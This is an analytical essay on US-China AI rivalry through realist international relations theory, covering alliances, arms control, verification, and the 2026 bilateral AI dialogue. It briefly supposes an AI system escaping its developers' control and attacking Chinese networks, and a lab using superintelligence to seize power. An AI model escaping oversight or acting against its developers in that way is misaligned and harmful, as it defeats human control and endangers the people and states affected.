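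The Commerce Department's order cut off the EU's access to Anthropic's models at an awkward time, as the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, had said on signing its declaration that "we say no to weaponised dependency", as quoted in Central Chronicle's *US says 'Pax Silica' declaration rejects weaponised dependency*. The EU signed anyway, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented this as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty.

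China's behaviour helps explain why. Helberg told Seth (2026), in *Can the US and its allies break China's grip on rare earths*, that allies "were really put on alert" by Chinese mineral controls. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but those controls did stop European car factories, and Japan was still short of some minerals in July. European governments had therefore felt both great powers' leverage within about fourteen months. The Chinese restrictions have lasted much longer than the American order did, and China keeps close ties with Russia, which is at war on the EU's border.

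So far Pax Silica has produced little. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding and unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico. Its few concrete projects include a manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University and a $50 million plan to speed AI goods through Panama. Bean notes that tracking those shipments could also help enforce export controls. If so, members would be helping Washington strengthen its control over the supply chain.

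In November 2026 the United States and nine of the partners signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the nine as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the Emirates. The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The EU did not sign. Singapore signed at about the time that Washington announced new licence requirements for advanced chips going there. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle".

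### Hosting data centres

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy propose a coalition of democracies that would pool their land, electricity, capital and supply chains to build data centres. They argue that even the United States can't build all the world's AI infrastructure alone. The allies also need help. All the major AI data centres reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than one site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, and Australia, Italy and South Korea have no large AI clusters publicly known to be running.

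Hosting data centers would not by itself make a country independent, because the June order applied to Anthropic wherever its models ran. An ally that provided land and power would still need a firm promise of access. It would have some leverage, though, because the American companies couldn't quickly move their data centers. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has suggested that the EU instead pool compute with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. That group would be more independent of Washington but would start with far fewer chips.

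The Gulf states have gone furthest in accepting American terms. The Emirates have reportedly committed about $148 billion to AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and have a framework with Washington for a five-gigawatt data centre campus. In return they accepted American export conditions and limits on their cooperation with China. Saudi Arabia's state AI company, Humain, has plans worth over $100 billion and has also aligned itself with American rules. Both countries get chips they might not have been able to buy without accepting these terms. The Emirates have kept some independence by developing their own open-weight models, called Falcon.

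### Balancing, bandwagoning or hedging?

Nearly all governments now praise both sovereignty and cooperation, so their statements are weak evidence of how they are responding. What they spend money on and what they give up are more informative.

| Response | What would count as evidence | The record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing against the United States | Large spending on independent frontier models, or joint action to limit American power | Proposals to pool compute, but little action |
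| Balancing against China | Accepting real costs, together with others, to reduce China's leverage | Pax Silica is a start, but binds nobody |
| Bandwagoning with the United States | Giving up Chinese partners in exchange for American technology | The Emirates, and to some extent Saudi Arabia |
| Hedging | Paying for an alternative that isn't needed yet | The EU, France and Japan |
| Free-riding | Relying on technology or protection that others pay for | Probably many countries that use open-weight models and build little |

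Hedging describes most of how other states have responded, but the word can easily cover anything a government does. A state hedges when it accepts a cost now to be safer later, such as by building a data centre when renting one would be cheaper. Buying whichever American or Chinese model is cheapest is not hedging. Europe's programmes qualify if governments actually provide the money.

The EU had proposed its sovereignty package and begun preparing to join Pax Silica before the June order, so these two moves, its biggest, don't show how it responded to the order. Macron's promise of extra funding is better evidence, though only a small piece. If governments find most of the missing €422 billion after a cutoff that lasted less than three weeks, a fairly mild threat will have been enough to make them pay for an alternative.

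A theory based on power alone would predict more resistance to the United States than other states have shown, because it has most of the world's AI compute. Walt's balance-of-threat theory fits their behaviour better, because China seems at least as threatening to many of them. But cost may explain their behaviour just as well. Even a government that badly wanted to balance against the United States in AI would have to pay to build its own frontier models or depend on Chinese ones.

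European governments have one strong source of leverage in ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Threatening to withhold these machines from the factories that supply American companies would be clear evidence of balancing against the United States. So far the Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales to China, largely at Washington's urging.

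## Can rivals who fear each other agree to limit AI?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither publicly accepted a limit on what it may build. Most realists would have expected this outcome, because a state that signs a limit has to worry that its rival will cheat, or will gain more from the agreement even if both sides comply. Some realists are more hopeful, because a state can sometimes make itself safer by cooperating than by competing.

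### Cheating and relative gains

Whether a state gains by cheating depends largely on how long it can hide it. Suppose an agreement is worth 2 points a month to each side for two years, and a state that secretly breaks it gains another 5 points a month until its rival finds out and the agreement collapses. An honest state gets 48 points in total. A state that cheats from the start gets 7 points a month until it is caught, so it gains more only if it can hide for about seven months. Good inspection therefore solves much of the problem, unless the cheating state can gain a decisive advantage before anyone notices.

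Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that solving the problem of cheating would not be enough, because states also care about relative gains. He wrote a state's utility as

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how much the state minds a gap. He expected *k* to be higher towards an old enemy than an old ally, and higher when the gains easily turn into power.

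If a deal is worth 3 to one side and 5 to the other, its utility to the first side is 3 − 2*k*. That falls below zero once *k* exceeds 1.5, so the first side refuses a deal that would have made it better off. The other side could prevent this by handing over 1, because both would then gain 4 and *k* would no longer matter. Trade negotiators do something like this when they balance one tariff cut against another. Balancing gains is much harder with AI, because nobody knows what a limit would be worth. A six-month pause in training large models might preserve the American lead, or it might give Chinese laboratories time to catch up, and each government could reasonably fear the outcome worse for it.

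The early history of nuclear weapons shows how this can defeat a proposal. Under the American Baruch Plan of 1946, an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. One study that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to make American dominance permanent. According to the same study, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else.

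### When relative gains matter less

Robert Powell argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that a gap in gains is dangerous if the partner could benefit from using it to attack. If war would be very destructive, a somewhat stronger partner still has no reason to attack, and the state can take the deal. In effect, Powell explains what determines Grieco's *k*. It should be fairly low between nuclear powers when the only danger is invasion, and higher when the gains would help a rival with hacking or spying, which it can do without starting a war. Washington and Beijing should therefore find it easier to share medical AI than tools for finding software flaws.

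Duncan Snidal gave a different reply in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), arguing that relative gains matter less when there are more states. If Grieco's example included a third state of similar size that was left out of the deal, the side that gains 3 would still fall behind its partner. But the other two states would gain only 2.5 on average, so it would move ahead of its rivals as a group.

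Snidal's argument gives little reason for optimism about agreements to limit AI, since two countries control about 90% of the compute used for frontier systems. But it does suggest why the two might cooperate against everyone else, for example by keeping dangerous models away from smaller states.

Charles Glaser argued in *Realists as Optimists* (1994) that self-help, the need for states to provide their own security, can itself be a reason to cooperate. He thought realists had focused on the danger of trusting a rival and neglected the dangers of competing with one, such as losing an arms race or frightening the rival into attacking. Suppose a government sees a 40% chance of falling dangerously behind in an open AI race, and a 15% chance that its rival would cheat its way ahead under an agreement. If it wants only to be secure, it should sign. If it saw only a 5% chance of falling dangerously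 behind in the race, it should refuse the same agreement. The United States is closer to the second position because it has most of the world's AI compute, though it might reconsider if it began to fear losing control of its own systems.

Glaser also argued that states should measure their gains by security rather than by weapons. If an agreement makes both sides harder to attack, neither has gained at the other's expense. But this works best when states can tell offensive systems from defensive ones and check that a rival is keeping its word, and both are hard with AI.

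### Why inspectors would struggle

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology also has civilian and military uses, but it occupies a small part of the economy, so an inspector at a nuclear power station learns very little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Aircraft are widespread, but a bomber looks different from an airliner. AI is widespread and its military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones, so inspectors could not check it thoroughly without seeing military and commercial secrets.

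Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to spread this problem to weapons that inspectors can now recognise. A warship needs room for its crew, for example, but a self-steering cargo ship could carry missile launchers without looking any different.

Vaynman and Volpe think governments could deliberately make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. A similar separation happened with missiles and space rockets, though not to help arms control. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos while the space rockets stayed above ground, so anyone with a satellite could tell which was which.

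An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set the rules. It might require every military system to carry a cryptographic mark, run on special hardware, make decisions in a way people can follow and undergo regular audits. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same rules to buy advanced military AI, much as buyers of civilian nuclear technology must accept safeguards. Companies would join for commercial reasons. The American chemical industry, for instance, faced losses of up to $600 million a year if it stayed outside the treaty banning chemical weapons.

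The plan's most serious weakness is that an unmarked system isn't necessarily civilian. A state that wanted to cheat would leave the mark off its military systems, and finding them would take the kind of search that the cartel is meant to avoid. Vaynman and Volpe also concede in a footnote that the cartel could work only if secret cheating brought no more than a small, brief advantage, and if the first country to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. If those conditions hold, states have much less to fear from AI. The cartel would also make military AI easier to see without limiting how powerful AI becomes.

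A limit on compute would be easier to check than a limit on military uses, because large data centres are hard to hide and few factories can make the best chips. But capping both countries at their present levels would make the American lead permanent, as the Soviet Union suspected the Baruch Plan would do in nuclear weapons. Capping them at the same level would make the United States give up most of its compute. The limit that is easiest to check may therefore be the one that most directly raises Grieco's problem of relative gains.

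### Showing restraint without a treaty

A leading state could also try to reassure its rivals by itself. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use an overwhelming lead in AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that such a lead is possible, but a rival that thought it was might attack to prevent it.

A government planning to dominate the world would make the same promises as a peaceful one. Expensive friendly gestures don't prove that a government is peaceful, because an aggressive one would also pay for them to avoid being attacked before it was strong enough. In Patell and Guest's basic model, a promise is credible only if an aggressive government would lose more by breaking it than it could gain by dominating everyone. A penalty that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a country that AI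 had made far richer, and its next leader might have different aims.

A rival is easier to reassure if it doubts that the United States will gain an overwhelming lead. If the rival would lose 1,000 by being dominated and 200 by going to war now, it should attack only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20%. If it is sure the United States will gain the lead, Washington must persuade it that the chance of the lead being abused is below 20%. If it sees only a 30% chance of such a lead, Washington need only persuade it that the chance of abuse is below about 67%.

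Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures, since each is weak alone:

| Measure | How it would reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave | The models would refuse to help with an attack | Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and retraining can cheaply undo the refusals |
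| Give Congress more control over first strikes, covert action and secret weapons programmes | A president would find it harder to act alone | Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival |
| Keep many AI chips in another country and use them remotely | The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked | The loss may be too small to matter, or American forces might take the chips back |
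| Build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | They would be useless for a first strike | The rival must trust that no ordinary weapons remain, and either side might fool the sensors |
| Install a switch that cuts power to military data centres after an American first strike | The punishment would need no further decision | An enemy might trigger it with false evidence |

The last three are speculative, and Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such a loss of sovereignty today. The first two are more realistic, but they can backfire. New rules on AI weapons might lead a rival to believe that such weapons are coming soon.

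### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In September 2026 American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI within their trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, he called for safeguards and Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That motive is close to a textbook concern with relative gains.

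The U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes written statements from the White House and the Chinese State Council side by side. They are almost identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Two days later, Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that Beijing still wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI.

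On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

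Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Xi had already used that language in September, so the phrase looks more like a restatement of China's position than a new commitment.

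Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne 2026: *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal 2026: *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen 2026: *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

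| Step | Evidence for it | What each side gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments' written accounts | Almost nothing |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written accounts | Some secrecy, if they use it |
| Sharing methods for testing models | Bessent's speech | Some information, depending on what they share |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks | Unknown |
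| Humans involved in military AI decisions | Bessent's account; China's account speaks of human control of AI in general | Little, since nobody has defined it |

### How deep do these agreements go?

In a 1996 article, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom measured an agreement's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. By that standard, the 2026 agreements are shallow. Neither government has promised to give up a weapon, a model or a chip, and Washington tightened its chip controls the week of the Shenzhen meeting.

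The promise to keep humans "involved" in military decisions is weaker than it sounds, because one officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute would satisfy it. Neither side could easily catch the other cheating, since a drone looks the same from outside whether or not its software waits for approval. Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower but clearer statement in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published it.

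The incident channel could be more useful than the rest. It requires no inspections and helps both sides in roughly the same way, so neither cheating nor relative gains is much of an obstacle. If an AI system that had escaped its developers' control began breaking into Chinese networks, an early warning might keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. Karl Mueller recommended this kind of dialogue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, as a way to make peace at least slightly more attractive to both rivals.

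But a government will be tempted to keep quiet about an accident, because reporting it reveals something about its AI and admits that it lost control. Beijing might also doubt the warning, since a state that had launched a real attack could call it an accident too. Glaser's argument gives both governments a reason to use the channel honestly, because each is safer if the other doesn't panic. They would be more likely to do so if they agreed in advance which incidents they must report and how quickly.

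## What does structural realism miss about AI?

Structural realism explains why the United States and China compete over AI, but it explains much less about how they compete. Companies build the technology and largely set its pace, and domestic politics shapes what each government does about it. Some of the talk of a race comes from people who profit from it. Because the theory specifies so little about technology, it can fit almost any outcome.

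### Companies that own the technology

AI development relies mainly on private money, unlike earlier American work on nuclear physics, space and the internet, which relied on public money. Segal notes that the US government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Pruet and colleagues think private spending on advanced AI may now be larger than the military research budget of nearly every country.

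This gives companies some powers that people usually associate with states. Segal thinks they could set technical and safety standards before governments do, or cut a weaker state off from models and computing power in a dispute over taxes. A breakthrough in one of their laboratories could surprise their own government. Companies can also strengthen a rival country. In August 2026, as the Chinese commentator Zhou Li notes, Meta published an open-weight version of its strongest model, which Chinese laboratories can download as easily as American laboratories can.

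Waltz answered a similar argument about multinational corporations in 1979. He agreed that states had never been the only actors in international politics, but thought that the major actors defined its structure. Governments also have courts and armies, and the June 2026 order showed that Washington could get a company's best models switched off within hours. Zhou Li writes that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has also pushed leading AI companies to discuss putting about 5% of their shares into a vehicle that the government would choose. China has spent a decade on "military-civil fusion", a programme to move technologies such as AI quickly from companies to its armed forces.

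This answer is weaker in the case of Anthropic and the Pentagon, which fell out in late 2025 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. But American forces were using Anthropic's model in operations against Iran at the time, so it was harder for the government to do without the company than to punish it.

Realists seem right that a great power would win a direct confrontation with one of its own companies. But a government can stop a laboratory's work much more easily than it can make one invent something. So it makes sense to treat American laboratories as a part of national power that the state only partly controls. A small country that depends on an American model may have more to fear from the company that runs it than from most governments.

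Segal warns that a laboratory that achieved superintelligence could launch cyberattacks or design new weapons to seize power. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) uses "systems transition" to mean a change in the kinds of actors that matter. It suggests that AI could cause one by giving companies, campaign groups and rich individuals more influence over world politics. It also acknowledges that Washington and Beijing still behave much as great powers always have.

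### Domestic politics and business

The balance of power between the United States and China changed little between 2024 and 2025, so it can't explain why American chip policy changed so much and so suddenly in that time.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a domestic explanation. A bet that AGI would arrive early had partly shaped Biden's chip controls, but several of Trump's officials did not share it. For them, winning meant getting the rest of the world to use American chips and software. Companies lobbied on both sides, with Anthropic wanting tighter controls and Nvidia wanting to sell its chips. Phenomenal World (2025) adds that American technology companies had earned as much as they could under the controls and were looking abroad again.

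Neoclassical realism, which the political scientist Gideon Rose named in 1998, tries to include such influences without giving up the structural account. It still treats anarchy and the distribution of power as the primary causes. They put pressure on a government, but its response depends on how its leaders see the threat, how much control they have over the economy and whose support they need. In this case, China's progress in AI put pressure on Washington, but the policy also depended on officials, who disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive, and on the companies that lobbied them.

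Neoclassical realists differ in how much they try to explain with domestic politics. *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?* (Slenzok, 2025) cites a classification by Norrin Ripsman and colleagues, in which the most modest version of the theory brings in domestic politics only when a state fails to behave as structural realism predicts. More ambitious versions use it to explain foreign policy in general, or international politics as a whole.

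Even the modest version helps explain events that look odd in purely structural terms, such as Nvidia's sales to China or the dismissal of federal AI staff in 2025. It also helps explain China's approach to AI. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the Communist Party's need to stay in control. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly reports that Chinese officials want widespread AI that they can monitor and steer. Whatever the balance of power, a government with these priorities might prefer thousands of well-supervised applications to one system that nobody fully understands.

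Neoclassical realism's drawback is that it can explain too much. Suppose structural realism predicts that a leading state will restrict chip exports. If a neoclassical realist adds three domestic factors, each either strong or weak, there are eight combinations. Unless the realist specifies in advance which combinations lead to restrictions, the theory can explain whichever policy the state adopts.

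Slenzok notes that a state in serious danger tends to act more like a single unit, while a safer one has more time for domestic disputes. If so, companies should lose influence over chip policy as China looks more dangerous, a prediction that would make structural realism easier to test. The November 2026 rule on rented chips fits this prediction because it arrived while AI was improving very quickly. But the rule also followed a chip-smuggling scandal, which is a good domestic explanation for it.

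Kirshner's deeper objection is that great powers are less like Waltz's competing firms than like the few large firms in an oligopoly, whose choices shape the market. They are usually secure enough to choose between several policies, and they act from ambition as well as fear. This describes the United States in AI well, because its decisions about chips largely determine what China and everyone else can buy.

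Biden's and Trump's officials disagreed about AGI, exports and regulation, but both wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. Structural realism still explains that shared aim, which domestic politics alone would not. The simplest approach is to use structural realism to explain the aim and domestic politics to explain the choice of means.

### How much of the race is rhetoric?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher quoted earlier, and three colleagues have traced how American companies used the idea of an AI race with China to get what they wanted from Washington. The Transformer article, written by one of those colleagues, gives several examples:

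- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal about Facebook users' data, warned that restrictions on American companies would help Chinese competitors.
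- In 2024 a campaign paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".
- OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules.

Politicians use the argument too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said America would beat China by innovating faster, not by adopting "European-style regulations".

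A claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it, and the Transformer article accepts that some people who make this one sincerely believe it. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry to earlier lobbies that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison is a good reason to check what China is actually doing.

Chinese government documents give little sign of a race to AGI. The "AI Plus" plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Beijing has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a serious state project would need. In a Party magazine in June 2026, Yang Jianlei described AI as a new tool of production and argued that China's strength lay in using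 it, given the country's electricity supply and millions of manufacturers.

Some Chinese companies, however, do seem to be pursuing AGI. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports that experts are less sure than they were that China isn't pursuing it. In a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made clear that he was devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that other laboratories also talk of AI that improves itself, though he called himself an outlier in how seriously he takes this. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, adds that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence.

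People in China and the United States may also mean different things by AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect it to come gradually, through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans more often imagine software that rapidly rewrites itself. Each vision suits its country's existing strengths, which are robotics in China and chips in the United States.

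Party publications have begun to discuss the dangers as well. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, warned on its website that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The warning did not include a call to slow AI development. A government that believes it has reason to be careful, but also to worry about who develops such AI first.

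On this evidence, "fiction" fairly describes the claim that Beijing is running a national project to reach superintelligence before Washington, but it is too strong a word for the race as a whole. The word also doesn't describe the Chinese laboratories well, and the evidence about them has changed since 2025.

A realist can reply, with some justification, that this rhetoric matters little because the United States would fear a country as strong as China whatever Altman said. Nobody could have persuaded Washington that it was in a race with Brazil. But the rhetoric can still make the rivalry worse. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the new American plan, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. Jervis's spiral would begin with reactions like this, although this is only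 one anecdote.

Anarchy also leaves much of the speed of AI development unexplained. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the race to AGI as mostly a contest among American companies. One government has authority over all of these companies and could slow them down. If China stopped work on AI, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be competing for the same customers. Fear of China matters mainly because it gives the US government a reason not to intervene.

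### Can anyone test the theory?

AI matters in Waltz's theory only by changing how capable states are. His treatment of nuclear weapons shows why this is a problem. He counted them as a change within the system, but he attributed much of the peace between the superpowers to them and to bipolarity. One of the most important causes of that peace therefore came from outside the structure he described.

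Whether AI favours attack, how quickly rivals can copy it and whether a small lead grows are facts about the technology. Jervis's work on offence and defence helps, but it adds a variable to Waltz's theory that can't be worked out from anarchy and the distribution of power. Two structural realists could agree completely about both and still make opposite predictions if only one of them thinks AI will be decisive.

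This makes it easy to explain events afterwards. If a state races, a realist can say it feared its rival, and if it holds back, that racing was too dangerous or too expensive. Slenzok doesn't think this necessarily undermines Mearsheimer's theory, and he cites Peter Toft's observation that offensive realism uses few variables for a social science theory. Slenzok's main objection is that Mearsheimer's conclusions don't follow from his assumptions.

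Slenzok first challenges Mearsheimer's treatment of uncertainty. Mearsheimer says that states can't be sure of each other's intentions, but also that they are rational and take each other's preferences into account. Slenzok replies that if states can't know anything about intentions, they can't plan strategically, and if they can know something, a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful. This dilemma is a little too neat, because a government may learn enough to make plans but not enough to trust a rival with its survival. Slenzok is right, though, that uncertainty alone doesn't require a state to assume the worst. That conclusion also depends on assuming that states put security above everything else.

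He also argues, as Kirshner does, that Mearsheimer confuses being dominant with trying to become dominant. Suppose a great power has a 95% chance of surviving the next fifty years if it leaves the balance of power alone, and a 99% chance if it becomes dominant. Whether it should try depends on what happens if it fails:

| Chance of survival after a failed attempt | Chance of success needed to justify trying |
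|---|---|
| 40% | 93% |
| 80% | 79% |
| 94% | 20% |

Most past bids for regional hegemony ended in ruin, so a state that cared only about survival would rarely have a reason to try. This objection is much weaker for an AI race than for a war of conquest, unless the race leads to a preventive attack or to AI that nobody can control. Trying to dominate AI is closer to the last row, because a country that spends heavily on data centres and still comes second has mostly lost money.

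Slenzok's point about diminishing returns applies better to AI. The more secure a state is, the less it should be willing to give up for a little more security. A country that could retaliate after any nuclear attack might reasonably trade part of its lead in AI for export revenue or cheaper magnets. American policy since 2025 looks more like this kind of bargaining than a policy of always putting security first.

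He and colleagues are more hopeful about where the rivalry is going. They think power can shift between the United States and China without a major war, because nuclear weapons deter direct attack, current military technology favours defence, and smaller states have more influence than they used to. They also expect advanced technology to spread too quickly for one country to keep a decisive weapon to itself. Through what they call soft balancing, states can resist a stronger power with institutions and economic pressure instead of arms.

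Some of this challenges structural realism less than it seems to. Waltz also expected nuclear weapons to make great powers cautious. The argument that technology spreads is plausible for AI models, which Chinese companies have copied quickly, but less so for compute, where the American lead has grown. He and colleagues also regard America's relative decline as nearly inevitable, but the compute figures don't support that.

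Their main precedent for a peaceful shift in power is the end of the Cold War, which shows that a superpower can lose its position without starting a great war. But the Soviet Union was the challenger, and it collapsed. The United States has never had to decide whether to let a rival overtake it.
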